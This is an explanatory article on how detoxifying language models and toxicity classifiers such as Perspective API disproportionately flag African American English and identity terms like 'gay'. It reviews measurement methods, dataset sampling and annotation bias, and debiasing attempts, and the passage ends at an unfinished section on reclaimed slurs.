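# Detoxifying language models and the suppression of minority dialects and identity terms

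## How language models are detoxified and how lost coverage is measured

Detoxification covers any change that developers make to a language model, its training data or its output so that the model produces less toxic text. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots and autocomplete, learn from huge collections of web pages that include slurs, threats and insults, and they sometimes produce similar text. Researchers have tried many remedies, and most of them work, at least by the usual measures. As a side effect, detoxified models often get worse at African American English (AAE), the rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and at text that mentions gay, Muslim or transgender people, even when the text is harmless. The evidence for this side effect comes from a handful of measures, each with its own quirks.

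### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model predicts text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the tokens so far. To generate text, a program draws a token from those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. To test a model, researchers run it over human-written text and record the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.

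Loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability a model gives each token, averaged over the tokens. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and lower is better for both. As an example with invented and generous numbers, a model might give the three tokens in "they are working" probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. Their losses are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.08, which average 1.39, and e to the power 1.39 gives a perplexity of 4. A model choosing among four equally likely tokens at every step would have the same perplexity. If a writer who speaks AAE instead writes "they be working", and the model gives "be" a probability of only 0.01 while the other two probabilities stay the same, the average loss rises to 2.46 and the perplexity almost triples, to 11.7.

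Studies of detoxification report either loss or perplexity. Adding a fixed amount to the loss multiplies the perplexity by a fixed factor; an extra 0.69 of loss, for example, doubles it. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) reports loss, and its ordinary model scored 2.40 per token on held-out web text, a perplexity of about 11. *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) reports perplexity. On either scale, the change from the ordinary model is what matters, because some kinds of text are harder for a model to begin with. Welbl and colleagues therefore subtract the ordinary model's loss from the detoxified model's loss on the same documents. If that gap is wider for one group's text than for another's, the first group has lost more coverage through detoxification.

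### Where detoxification acts

Developers can detoxify a language model at four points. First, they can score every training document for toxicity and drop those above some threshold. Second, they can change the weights, the numbers inside the model that training sets, by training a finished model further on clean text or on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Third, they can leave the weights alone and alter the next-token probabilities while the model is writing. The crudest method sets the probability of every word on a list of profanities to zero, while subtler ones steer the writing with a toxicity classifier, a model that scores how likely readers are to find a text toxic. Fourth, they can put filters around the finished model. The system writes several answers and returns the least toxic, or a separate guard model blocks whatever it classes as unsafe.

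All of these methods require a decision about which text is toxic. Xu and colleagues point out that every method they tested relies on text that people have labelled toxic or non-toxic, either directly or through a classifier trained on the labels. If those labels are skewed against a dialect or an identity term, the skew can enter at any of the four points. The kind of damage depends on the method. A model that never saw AAE in training has little AAE ability to restore, whereas an outside filter leaves the ability in place but stops users from reaching it.

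### What a toxicity score means

Most of this research took its definition of toxicity from Perspective API, a free service that Jigsaw, a unit of Google, launched in 2017 to help publishers moderate comments. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines a toxic comment as a "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a ...". The service also scores insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity separately, but detoxification studies mostly use the general toxicity score.

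*A New Generation of Perspective API* (Lees, Sorensen and colleagues, 2022) describes the output of Jigsaw's model, a score from 0 to 1, as the probability that a text is toxic. Welbl and colleagues stress that a text scored 0.7 need not be more severe than one scored 0.5; the classifier only gives it a higher probability of being toxic. A routine insult can therefore score higher than a politely worded threat.

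Researchers disagree about how well Perspective's toxicity score works as a probability. Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020), in *RealToxicityPrompts*, treat it as one because Jigsaw calibrates it, adjusting the raw output so that about 80% of texts scored 0.8 should be toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, object that Jigsaw normalised the scores on a collection in which half the texts were toxic, unlike any real corpus.

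A short calculation supports the objection. Let *s* be the score and *π* the true share of toxic text in the material under study. If the two collections differ only in their share of toxic text, the corrected probability is *sπ* / (*sπ* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *π*)). Where 5% of texts are toxic, a score of 0.9 corresponds to a probability of about 0.32, and a score of 0.5 to a probability of 0.05. The usual cut-off of 0.5 is therefore a convention, and on mostly clean text it can flag many harmless documents.

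The public definition requires a text to be both rude and likely to drive people away, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the instructions for annotators require only one of the two. A text that looks rude can therefore be labeled toxic even if nobody in the conversation would have minded. Perspective also scores each text in isolation, without information about who is speaking to whom, so the same words get the same score whether they come from a friend or a stalker.

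Perspective's scores still have some value. *RealToxicityPrompts* reports that three of its authors judged 100 web documents by hand and agreed with Perspective 88% of the time. On 100 texts written by GPT-2, a 2019 model from OpenAI, they agreed 80% of the time, and the correlation between their judgements and the scores was 0.65, down from 0.83 for the web documents. A drop is expected because Jigsaw built the classifier for comments written by people. But these samples are small, and overall agreement is weak evidence of accuracy for any particular dialect or group.

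Researchers have nevertheless relied heavily on Perspective. Of the 241 papers that Hartmann and colleagues surveyed, 29 used it to filter training text and 61 used it to evaluate language models. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will stay active only until December 31, 2026, and Jigsaw will not help users migrate to a replacement.

### Grading a model by its worst continuations

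Gehman and colleagues built the standard test of a model's toxicity from 100,000 sentences on web pages linked from Reddit, drawing equal numbers from four bands of Perspective toxicity score. They used the first half of each sentence as a prompt. Perspective rates about 22,000 of the prompts themselves as toxic and about 77,000 as non-toxic. The model being tested continues each prompt 25 times, by up to 20 tokens, and Perspective scores every continuation.

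Expected maximum toxicity is the highest of a prompt's 25 scores, averaged over all prompts. The probability of toxicity is the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 continuations scores 0.5 or more (some later papers write "above 0.5"). If 24 continuations of a prompt score 0.1 and one scores 0.6, the mean is only 0.12, but the prompt contributes 0.6 to the expected maximum toxicity and counts toward the probability of toxicity.

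Expected maximum toxicity and probability of toxicity both measure the worst case by design, and they are easy to misread. GPT-2 scored 0.51 and 0.48 respectively on non-toxic prompts, and 0.75 and 0.88 on toxic ones. A toxicity rate of 2.6% per continuation would produce the 0.48 if every prompt carried the same risk, so that figure doesn't mean that half of GPT-2's output was toxic.

Welbl and colleagues observed that continuations of 20 tokens often give too little context to judge toxicity, and that cutting text off at a fixed length can shorten an innocent word to a vulgar one. Jigsaw also retrained its classifier without version numbers, so scores changed over time. Hartmann and colleagues cite a rescoring of the same prompts with a later version, in which about 10,000 changed from toxic to non-toxic and only 232 changed the other way. Results from different years are hard to compare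 unless someone rescores all the text with the same version.

The more serious limitation for minority language is that the test penalizes high toxicity scores but not omissions. A harmless continuation about a gay couple counts against the model if Perspective scores it above the threshold, but a model that never mentions gay people is not penalized. A developer who watches only these two numbers cannot detect lost coverage, which has to be measured separately on text from or about the groups concerned.

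### Finding African American English on Twitter

Millions of people in the United States speak AAE. Its grammar marks distinctions that mainstream American English leaves to adverbs or context. Habitual "be" marks a repeated action, so "I be tripping" describes a habit, while "I'm tripping" describes the present moment. Completive "done" marks an action as finished, as in "I done laughed so hard that I'm weak", and "gone" or "gon" marks the future, as in "she gon be single". These AAE examples come from tweets that Blodgett, Green and O'Connor (2016) collected in *Demographic Dialectal Variation in Social Media*. Their TwitterAAE corpus became the main source of AAE text in this field.

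Tweets carry no label for dialect, so Blodgett, Green and O'Connor inferred it. They started with 59.2 million location-tagged tweets that 2.8 million users in the United States sent in 2013. For each tweet, they looked up the Census block group, an area of typically 600 to 3,000 people, and recorded the percentages of residents who were white, Black, Hispanic or Asian. They then averaged each of these four percentages over each user's tweets.

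A statistical model then learned a vocabulary for each of the four categories by repeatedly assigning every word of every tweet to one of them until the assignments settled. The chance that a word goes to a given category depends on two factors multiplied together. The first is how common the word already is in that category. The second is the number of other words in the tweet assigned to that category, plus ten times the user's Census share for it. The researchers chose the multiplier of ten, which makes the neighbourhood count as much as ten words of evidence, about the length of an average tweet. For example, if a user's tweets come from areas that are 60% Black, but none of the words in a ten-word tweet end up in the African American category, the tweet's estimated share of that category falls to 6 in 20, or 30%. The estimate can therefore vary between tweets by the same person, since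 people write differently on different occasions.

Blodgett and colleagues built a corpus of 830,000 "African American-aligned" tweets and another of 7.3 million "white-aligned" ones, each from users with at least 80% of their words in that category. The label "White-aligned English" in later studies comes from this work. Blodgett and colleagues checked the corpora against what linguists know about AAE. In the African American-aligned corpus, habitual "be" was about 12 times as common as in the white-aligned one, and 30 of 31 spellings that reflect known AAE pronunciations, such as "iont" for "I don't", were also more common.

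The method therefore finds AAE but doesn't identify its speakers. Not all African Americans speak AAE, and some people who speak it are not African American. The Census figures describe the people who live near where a tweet was sent, and Blodgett and colleagues call them a "rough proxy" for the author's likely demographics. The vocabulary the model learned also includes abbreviations and internet spellings unrelated to grammar. The three grammatical markers were most frequent in tweets with an estimated 70% to 80% share of African American vocabulary and rarer in tweets with higher shares, perhaps because those tweets are shorter. When a study reports a loss on "AAE tweets", part of the loss may reflect spelling, topic or informality. Comparing each model with its undetoxified version reduces this problem. Using matched pairs, in which the same message appears in AAE and in White-aligned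 English, reduces it further, and Xu and colleagues used tweets of that kind.

### Two ways of losing a group

According to Xu and colleagues, when a model handles AAE badly, AAE speakers have to switch into mainstream English to get decent service, which is tiresome and demeaning, and some will stop using the system. Language software had this problem well before chatbots were detoxified. Blodgett and colleagues ran a popular language-identification tool over their two corpora, and it classified 13.2% of the African American-aligned tweets as not English, against 7.6% of the white-aligned ones. They hand-checked 300 tweets from both corpora that this tool and Twitter's own tool had classified as non-English, and found that only three were clearly in another language.

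A model may also avoid mentioning a group, such as Muslims or gay people, even if it writes fluent mainstream English. Xu and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Zo, which would discuss Christianity but not Islam. They argue that this stigmatises the people whose identity the system avoids and deprives everyone else of informed conversation on the subject. Poor dialect coverage and avoidance of topics can occur separately and require different test material, so Welbl and colleagues measured dialect coverage on TwitterAAE and topic coverage on Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnic backgrounds.

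Loss detects the first harm much better than the second. Filtering a model's finished answers leaves its next-token probabilities unchanged, so Xu and colleagues did not report perplexity for output filtering. One can treat the model and filter as a single system and calculate its loss, but Welbl and colleagues proved that this hardly helps. Suppose the filter accepts any given text with a probability of at least *ε*. The combined system then produces that text at least *ε* times as often as the model alone, so the loss over the whole text can rise by at most −ln *ε*, or −(ln *ε*)/*n* per token for a text of *n* tokens.

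If a filter removes 99 of every 100 texts that mention women actors and passes everything else, the bound means that loss on a 100-token text can rise by no more than 0.046 per token. That raises perplexity by less than 5%, even though texts about these women have become up to 100 times rarer. A large loss gap is therefore good evidence of bias, but a small one does little to rule it out. Researchers have to read a filtered system's output, or pay other people to read it, to find out which topics it still covers.

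## How toxicity classifiers came to penalise identity terms and African American English

The classifiers that developers use to filter text and steer language models were trained to recognise toxicity from comments that people had labelled by hand. Researchers at Jigsaw noticed that early versions of their classifier gave very high toxicity scores to harmless sentences such as "I am a gay man". In *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (2017), Dixon, Li and colleagues traced the errors to a skew in the training data. In 2019 two other teams reported a similar problem with AAE, and that one has proved harder to fix.

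### Identity terms in Wikipedia comments

Dixon and colleagues worked with 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages, where editors discuss articles. Raters had labelled each comment toxic or non-toxic, using Perspective API's published definition of toxicity. The researchers listed 51 identity terms and compared how often each appeared in toxic comments and in comments overall.

| Term | Share of toxic comments | Share of all comments |
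|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% |
| lesbian | 0.1% | 0.04% |
| muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% |
| black | 0.7% | 0.6% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% |
| heterosexual | 0.02% | 0.03% |
| bisexual | 0.01% | 0.03% |

To see the effect of such a skew, suppose that 1,000 of 10,000 training comments are toxic, and that "gay" appears in 60 toxic comments and 60 harmless ones. The odds that a random comment is toxic are 1 to 9, but for a comment that contains "gay" they are 1 to 1. A simple classifier that weighs each word separately will therefore multiply the odds of toxicity by nine whenever "gay" appears, regardless of the other words in the comment.

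If the other words in "I am a gay man" are equally common in toxic and harmless comments, the sentence gets a 50% probability of being toxic, compared with 10% without "gay". The word raises this harmless sentence to the usual cut-off of 50%, so anything slightly rude will push it over. Adding a word that doubles the odds, for example, gives a probability of 67% with "gay" and 18% without it.

The real data were somewhat worse than these invented numbers. Of the held-out comments Dixon and colleagues used for testing, 9.6% were toxic. If the training comments had the same share, the rounded frequencies in the table imply that about 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic, and that the word raised the odds of toxicity roughly thirteenfold.

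Dixon and colleagues used a neural network that takes neighbouring words into account, so in principle it could have learned to distinguish an insult from a self-description. But its training data contained so few harmless uses of "gay" that classifying them as toxic barely increased its training error.

Dixon and colleagues added the missing harmless uses to the training data. In the example above, 480 more harmless comments containing "gay" would bring the toxic share of such comments down to 60 in 600, the same 10% as in the original collection. The researchers took 4,620 passages from Wikipedia articles and assumed they were harmless; a check of 1,000 found that 99.5% were. They also matched the new passages to the comments by length, because toxic comments tend to be short and the network was sensitive to length. As a control, they trained another version of the network with 4,620 randomly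 chosen passages instead.

To test the result, they put identity terms into templates such as "I am a [term] person, ask me anything" and "I hate all [term]", producing 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. They measured the gap between each term's false-positive rate and the overall rate, then added up the gaps. The total fell 29%, from 74.1 to 52.9, whereas with random passages it rose slightly, to 77.7. Each gap can be at most 1, so these totals presumably pool the ten copies of each version that they trained, which would make the average gap about 0.15 before the remedy and 0.11 after it. The equivalent total for false-negative rates also fell, and performance on ordinary comments hardly changed.

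The fix took little effort and partly worked, but it requires someone to list the right words in advance. Template sentences are also far simpler than what people write in arguments.

The harm a biased score does depends on how it is used. Dixon and colleagues point out that if a website deletes every comment above a threshold, people will struggle to discuss gay life there. If moderators instead read the highest-scoring comments first and publish the harmless ones, comments that mention gay people may appear sooner than others. A developer who drops high-scoring documents from a training set is using the score as the website that deletes comments does.

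### Separating the kinds of error

Borkan, Dixon and colleagues (2019), in *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification*, wanted measures that do not depend on where a user of the classifier sets the threshold. They started from a standard measure called AUC (area under the curve). Pick one toxic and one harmless comment at random: AUC is the probability that the toxic one gets the higher score. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. Borkan and colleagues calculate it in three ways for each group:

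- **Subgroup AUC** uses toxic and harmless comments that both mention the group. A low value means that the classifier cannot tell abuse of the group from ordinary talk about it.
- **BPSN AUC** (background positive, subgroup negative) compares harmless comments that mention the group with toxic comments that don't. A low value points to false positives.
- **BNSP AUC** (background negative, subgroup positive) compares toxic comments that mention the group with harmless comments that don't. A low value points to missed abuse.

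They applied these measures to the first and sixth versions of Perspective's toxicity classifier. Jigsaw had built the sixth using the remedy from Dixon and colleagues. On the template sentences, the BPSN AUC rose from 0.57 to 0.84 for "gay", from 0.67 to 0.98 for "lesbian" and from 0.43 to 0.91 for "homosexual". The 0.43 means that a harmless sentence containing "homosexual" scored higher than a toxic sentence without the word more than half the time. The subgroup AUC for "gay" was already 0.98 in the first version, so the classifier could reliably tell "I am gay" from "I hate all gay people", but it scored both too high.

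Borkan and colleagues also compared harmless sentences with each other and found almost no improvement. In the first version, a harmless sentence containing "gay" scored as more toxic than a harmless background sentence about 98% of the time. In the sixth, it did so about 97% of the time. The remedy had moved these sentences below most of the toxic ones, but not down to the level of ordinary text. Anyone who filters with a strict threshold would still remove harmless sentences about gay people before most other harmless sentences.

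The same comparison shows that word counts can't be the whole explanation. "Bisexual" was rarer in toxic talk-page comments than in comments overall, but Perspective's first version still gave higher toxicity scores to harmless sentences containing it. The network may have treated "bisexual" much like related words it had seen in insults.

For a more realistic test, Borkan and colleagues had crowdworkers label 1.8 million comments from online forums for toxicity, and 450,000 of those for the groups they mentioned. Raters judged 8% of all comments toxic, compared with 28% of those that mentioned homosexuality and 21% of those that mentioned transgender people. The sixth version did better than the first mainly on comments under 100 characters, because most of the harmless text Jigsaw had added was short. Results across comments of all lengths changed much less. For groups about which Jigsaw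 had added no text, such as Black and Asian people, results did not improve even on short comments.

All of these measures assume that the toxicity labels in the test data are correct, as Borkan and colleagues acknowledge. That assumption is safe for a template like "I hate all [term]", but with AAE, whether the labels are correct is the main point in dispute.

### False positives on African American English

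*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examined two collections of tweets that researchers often use to train classifiers. The first, published by Thomas Davidson and colleagues in 2017, contains 24,783 tweets that crowdworkers labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither. The second, published by Antigoni-Maria Founta and colleagues in 2018, contains about 100,000 tweets labelled as hateful, abusive, spam or none of these. Sap and colleagues estimated each tweet's dialect with the model of Blodgett and colleagues. The estimated probability that a tweet was in African American English correlated with the "offensive" label at 0.42 in the Davidson data and with the "abusive" label at 0.35 in the Founta data.

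They then trained a classifier on each collection and tested it on held-out tweets. The Davidson classifier marked 46.3% of non-offensive AAE tweets as offensive, against 9.0% of non-offensive tweets in White-aligned English. The Founta classifier wrongly marked 26.0% of AAE tweets as abusive, against 4.5% of White-aligned ones. It also labelled as harmless 30.5% of the White-aligned tweets that annotators had called hateful, abusive or spam, against 4.2% of such tweets in AAE.

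The 46.3% is the most quoted of these numbers and probably the least reliable. Xia, Field and Tsvetkov (2020), in *Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, split the Davidson data in the same way and found that annotators had labelled 97% of the AAE tweets in the test portion toxic. That left only 49 tweets that could be false positives, so chance alone could move the rate by about 14 percentage points in either direction. Even a rate 14 points lower would be far above 9%, and the Founta result is less affected by this problem because annotators had labelled 71% of its AAE tweets toxic.

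The Davidson classifier was more accurate on AAE (94.3%) than on White-aligned English (87.5%), despite its false positives, because these annotators had flagged 97% of the AAE examples. A program that flagged all AAE would agree with them 97% of the time, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would see nothing wrong.

Because a model had predicted the dialects, Sap and colleagues repeated the test on tweets by people who had stated their race. They used 5.4 million tweets from 4,132 survey participants, of whom 3,184 were white and 374 African American. The Davidson classifier gave tweets by African American authors an average probability of 20.0% of being offensive, against 13.5% for white authors. For the Founta classifier's "abusive" label, the averages were 10.8% and 7.4%. These gaps are smaller than those between dialects, as one would expect, because many African Americans tweet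 in mainstream English some or all of the time. But nobody had labelled these tweets for toxicity, so Sap and colleagues had to assume that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another.

Perspective's toxicity scores, which Sap and colleagues collected in December 2018, also correlated with AAE, at 0.31 in the Davidson data and 0.45 in the Founta data. In a random sample from Blodgett and colleagues' general collection of tweets, the correlation was only 0.06. Much of the link between AAE and toxicity therefore seems to come from how researchers assembled the abuse datasets.

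### Sampling bias

Founta and colleagues estimate that between 0.1% and 3% of tweets are abusive, depending on the type of abuse. Labelling random tweets would waste most of the annotators' time, so researchers search for keywords instead. In *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019) explain how this skewed the 2017 collection, which Davidson had helped to build, towards AAE. His team began with thousands of terms from Hatebase, a crowdsourced list of hate speech. Some of the terms common in AAE were also much more frequent on Twitter than the rest of the list, so the search returned a disproportionate number of AAE tweets, nearly all containing a listed word.

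Xia and colleagues made a rough check of the effect by searching several collections of text for 20 words picked at random from Hatebase. About 20% of the texts in the abuse datasets contained at least one of the words, compared with about 2% of ordinary AAE tweets. The AAE in the abuse datasets comes mostly from tweets that someone found by searching for slurs, just as "gay" appeared mostly in insults in the Wikipedia classifier's training data.

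To test the consequences, Davidson and colleagues trained a simple classifier on each of five Twitter datasets, using counts of words and short phrases. The datasets were the Davidson and Founta collections, one by Waseem and Hovy, a partly relabelled version by Waseem, and one by Golbeck and colleagues. They then ran all five classifiers on 1,000 random samples of 1,000 tweets from each of two groups: 1.1 million tweets from users whose language the Blodgett model aligned with Black neighbourhoods, and 14.5 million from users whose language it aligned with white ones.

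Every classifier applied at least one of its negative labels significantly more often to black-aligned tweets. The Davidson classifier labelled 17.3% of them offensive, against 6.5% of white-aligned tweets, and the Founta classifier labelled 17.8% abusive, against 8.0%. The only label applied significantly more often to white-aligned tweets was "racism" in the Waseem and Hovy data, which the classifier gave to at most 0.3% of tweets in either group. The racist examples in that dataset were mostly anti-Muslim, and Sap and colleagues report that a single user wrote 99% of them, so the classifier had little chance to learn to recognise anti-Black racism.

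### Annotation bias

Raters can also introduce bias. They usually see a tweet's text without its author or the conversation around it, and many of them don't speak AAE. To test whether context would change their judgements, Sap and colleagues took 1,351 tweets from the Davidson and Founta collections and got five ratings per tweet under each of three conditions. The control group saw only the text, a second group also saw a program's estimate of the tweet's dialect, and a third group also saw the author's likely race, inferred from that dialect.

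In 42.5% of ratings in the control group, the rater judged that an AAE tweet could offend someone. This share fell to 33.1% when raters saw the dialect and to 30.1% when they saw the author's likely race. When raters were asked whether the tweet offended them personally, the share who said it did fell from 26.9% to 18.0% with information about race, but did not change significantly with information about dialect.

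The experiment is weaker evidence of annotator error than it may seem, because the instructions for both informed groups also said that certain words, including the suffix "-ass" and the variant of the n-word that ends in "a", are harmless in AAE. Raters who then marked fewer such tweets as offensive may have been following instructions. Sap and colleagues add that people may change their answers to avoid looking prejudiced, and that about 75% of their raters were white. The experiment shows that a dataset's labels depend heavily on what its creators tell the raters, but it can't show which set of labels is right.

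Prejudice among raters might also play a part. For *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues asked 641 people in the United States to rate 15 posts, five of them in AAE without swearing, and then asked about their beliefs. Ratings of the AAE posts' offensiveness were not significantly linked to any of these beliefs or to the rater's race. Raters with more racist beliefs tended to rate the AAE posts as more racist, but the correlation was 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation in those ratings.

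A second part of the study used 173 raters and 571 posts, some with swearing or reclaimed slurs. Here conservative raters judged AAE posts somewhat more offensive and more racist than liberal raters did. But the strongest effect in the study was that people with more racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as much less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51 in the group of 641. Raters' prejudices seem to hide abuse of Black people more than they create false alarms about AAE.

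This also makes it doubtful that changing who rates the posts would be enough. Black and white raters did not differ detectably on the five AAE posts, although so few posts are weak evidence for a general conclusion. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled Waseem's dataset, yet a classifier trained on it still marked black-aligned tweets as sexist twice as often as white-aligned ones.

### Dialect or profanity?

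These numbers could arise without any bias against a dialect if the AAE tweets in these collections contain more swearing and slurs, which a toxicity classifier is supposed to react to. Davidson and colleagues found the "-a" variant of the n-word in 2.25% of their black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of the white-aligned ones, and "bitch" in 1.7% and 0.5%. They therefore repeated the comparison using only tweets that contained one of these words. The table gives the rate at which each classifier applied a label to black-aligned tweets, divided by the rate for white-aligned tweets.

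| Training data and label | All tweets | Tweets with the n-word variant | Tweets with "bitch" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waseem and Hovy, sexism | 1.72 | 1.48 | 1.02 |
| Waseem, sexism | 1.99 | 1.55 | 1.20 |
| Davidson, hate | 2.57 | 0.90 | 1.15 |
| Davidson, offensive | 2.65 | 1.20 | 1.00 |
| Golbeck, harassment | 1.40 | 1.10 | 1.09 |
| Founta, hate | 1.81 | 0.98 | 2.73 |
| Founta, abusive | 2.24 | 1.30 | 0.96 |

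Most of the ratios shrink towards 1, so vocabulary matters. But some of the shrinking is automatic, because the Davidson classifier marked about 99% of tweets containing "bitch" as offensive in both groups, which leaves almost no room for a difference.

By a rough estimate, these two words account for part of the overall gaps. The Founta classifier labelled 11.1% of black-aligned tweets and 6.1% of white-aligned tweets as hate, a gap of 5 percentage points. It gave that label to more than 90% of tweets with the n-word variant. Multiplied by the word's frequency, that rate accounts for about 2 of the 5 points. For the Davidson classifier's "offensive" label, the n-word variant and "bitch" together account for about 2 points of a gap of nearly 11. Other swearwords, which Davidson and colleagues did not control for, could explain some of the remainder.

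Sap and colleagues ran a similar test on the labels themselves. For each word in the vocabulary, they removed all tweets containing it and recalculated the correlation between AAE and each label. Almost all the correlations persisted. The exception was the "hateful" label in the Founta data, where removing tweets with the n-word variant cut the correlation from 0.14 to 0.05. But they removed only one word at a time, and the other correlations might not persist if tweets containing any swearword were removed together.

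Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, give the objection more support. In the Founta data, the toxic label correlated more strongly with swearwords (0.67) than with AAE (0.41). A classifier they trained on these data wrongly flagged 65% of non-toxic tweets containing swearwords, compared with 17% of non-toxic AAE tweets.

The profanity objection probably explains a large part of the effect, but it is less convincing as a defence of the classifiers. In an example from Sap and colleagues, Perspective scored "I saw his ass yesterday" at 95% and "I saw him yesterday" at 6%. Speakers of AAE use the first sentence as a neutral way of saying the second, and neither would drive anyone out of a conversation. Under Perspective's published definition of toxicity, a swearword is at most a clue, and a less reliable one in AAE. A website that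 bans all swearing could reasonably count both the word and the sentence as violations, but it would be enforcing a different rule.

These studies lacked the data to determine how much of the effect comes from grammar or harmless vocabulary. Davidson and colleagues suspect that innocuous features of AAE also raise the scores, but they did not identify any. They also note that the Blodgett model may detect AAE partly by the same words that the abuse datasets associate with toxicity. A clean test would need tweets labelled for toxicity by people who know the dialect, along with the tweet writers' actual race.

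### Attempts to remove the bias

Adding harmless text to the training data worked fairly well for identity terms because a developer can search an encyclopedia for a word like "gay". No list of words defines a dialect, and Wikipedia articles aren't written in African American English. Researchers have therefore tried to make classifiers ignore the dialect or to correct the labels.

Xia and colleagues tried to make the classifier ignore dialect through adversarial training. One part of their system, the encoder, turns a tweet into a list of numbers. A classifier predicts toxicity from the numbers, while a second network, the adversary, tries to predict from them whether the tweet is in AAE. Training alternates between two steps. The adversary first learns to spot AAE as well as it can. The encoder and classifier then adjust to reduce the quantity

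*α* × (error in predicting toxicity) + (1 − *α*) × (distance of the adversary's guess from 50%).

The second term rewards the encoder when the adversary can do no better than random guessing. Xia and colleagues set *α* to 0.05 after finding that the results depended heavily on its value.

Trained on the Founta data, the system wrongly marked 17.7% of AAE tweets as abusive, down from 20.9%. On ordinary AAE tweets, which the researchers assumed were all harmless, the rate fell from 16.4% to 14.3%. Accuracy dropped by about one point. The method failed on the Davidson data, where the false-positive rate rose from 38.3% to 42.6%, although this result is again based on the 49 tweets. The adversary could still detect a good deal of AAE at the end of training, and when Xia and colleagues trained for longer to remove more of the dialect, the classifier's accuracy collapsed. If nearly all the AAE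 in a dataset is labelled toxic, removing what a classifier has learned about the dialect also removes much of what it has learned about toxicity.

Zhou and colleagues compared several other methods on the Founta data. One was an ensemble that trained the full classifier alongside a weak model whose only input was the estimated dialect. Because the weak model captures what can be predicted from dialect alone, training pushes the full classifier less towards learning those predictions. The developer discards the weak model after training. Other methods trained the classifier on a selected third of the tweets. The most successful selection kept "hard" tweets, those for which a classifier gives the correct label a low probability throughout training.

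Zhou and colleagues also tried relabelling tweets. They used GPT-3, a 2020 language model from OpenAI, to translate AAE tweets labelled toxic into White-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation harmless, they changed the original tweet's label to harmless, which altered 954 of 8,260 labels. The table shows each method's false-positive rate on AAE tweets and how often the resulting classifier flagged tweets by self-identified African American and white users.

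| Method | False positives on AAE | Flagged, African American authors | Flagged, white authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 16.8% | 12.6% | 7.2% |
| Ensemble | 16.1% | 12.6% | 7.5% |
| Training on "hard" tweets | 13.7% | 11.7% | 6.4% |
| Relabelling | 12.7% | 10.6% | 6.9% |

The ensemble had almost no effect. Training on hard tweets reduced false positives on AAE, but it lowered the flagging rate for white authors proportionally more, so the ratio between the groups rose from 1.74 to 1.84. Relabelling reduced both the false positives and the ratio the most, but the classifier still flagged African American authors 1.5 times as often as white ones.

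The relabelling result also calls for caution. GPT-3 sometimes removed the swearing along with the dialect, as when it turned "yo ass" into "you", so part of the gain may come from greater tolerance of profanity. Three of the researchers checked 50 of the changed labels and on average agreed with 84%. The researchers advise against using the method in practice, partly because GPT-3 had probably seen little AAE. Their general conclusion, that correcting the labels works better than compensating for them during training, seems sound. It also implies that developers need people who know the dialect, and hiring them costs more than using an algorithm.

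Bias against identity terms proved harder to remove than early results suggested. In *Don't Just Clean It, Proxy Clean It*, Panda, Kobren and colleagues (2022) report that deleting the terms from the training data did not reduce false positives for "gay" or "homosexual" in BERT, a Google language model that had already learned from large amounts of text. They suspect that such a model has learned which words tend to accompany "gay" and associates the term with toxicity through them.

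Their method, word dropout, therefore masks both identity terms and the words that often appear with them. They score each word in the training data from −1 (never appears with an identity term) to 1 (always does) by comparing how often the two appear together with how often they would by chance, and they mask every word above a chosen threshold. They report that this cut false positives for "gay" and "homosexual" by more than 60% on the Wikipedia comments from Dixon and colleagues and slightly improved accuracy.

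### A benchmark from 2025

Older classifiers remain in use, and at least one still scores AAE as more toxic. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, a public BERT classifier trained on comments from a Jigsaw competition, on 10,000 tweets in AAE and 10,000 in mainstream American English from the collection by Blodgett and colleagues. The average toxicity score was 0.279 for AAE and 0.148 for mainstream English. Ghimire describes this as 1.8 times as toxic, though the ratio is closer to 1.9. The average "identity hate" score was 8.8 times as high for AAE, at 0.046 against 0.005.

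The median toxicity score for AAE was only about 0.05, so toxic-bert gave most of these tweets very low scores, and a minority with high scores pulled up the mean. Ghimire did not control for swearing, which may well be what sets those high-scoring tweets apart. He also assumed that all 20,000 tweets were harmless, used a model to identify the dialects, and tested only one classifier, whose documentation now recommends a successor. The study, by one independent researcher, confirms that the old pattern persists in a widely available tool, but it provides little evidence about newer classifiers.

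Ghimire also built a web page where visitors can score sentences with toxic-bert and adjust the threshold. In one of his examples, "That Christian guy is pointing a gun at that lady" scores 0.68, and the same sentence about a Muslim scores 0.90. At a threshold of 0.7, only the second counts as toxic.

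## Reclaimed slurs and queer speech scored as abuse

Reclaimed slurs are harder to classify than statements like "I am a gay man." That sentence is harmless no matter who writes it, so developers may be able to correct a classifier that flags it by training it on enough harmless examples. Members of a targeted group use reclaimed slurs among themselves with pride or affection, while outsiders use the same words, sometimes in identical sentences, as abuse. Whether a use is abusive can depend entirely on who is writing and for whom, and a toxicity classifier usually receives only the text.

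### Drag queens and white nationalists

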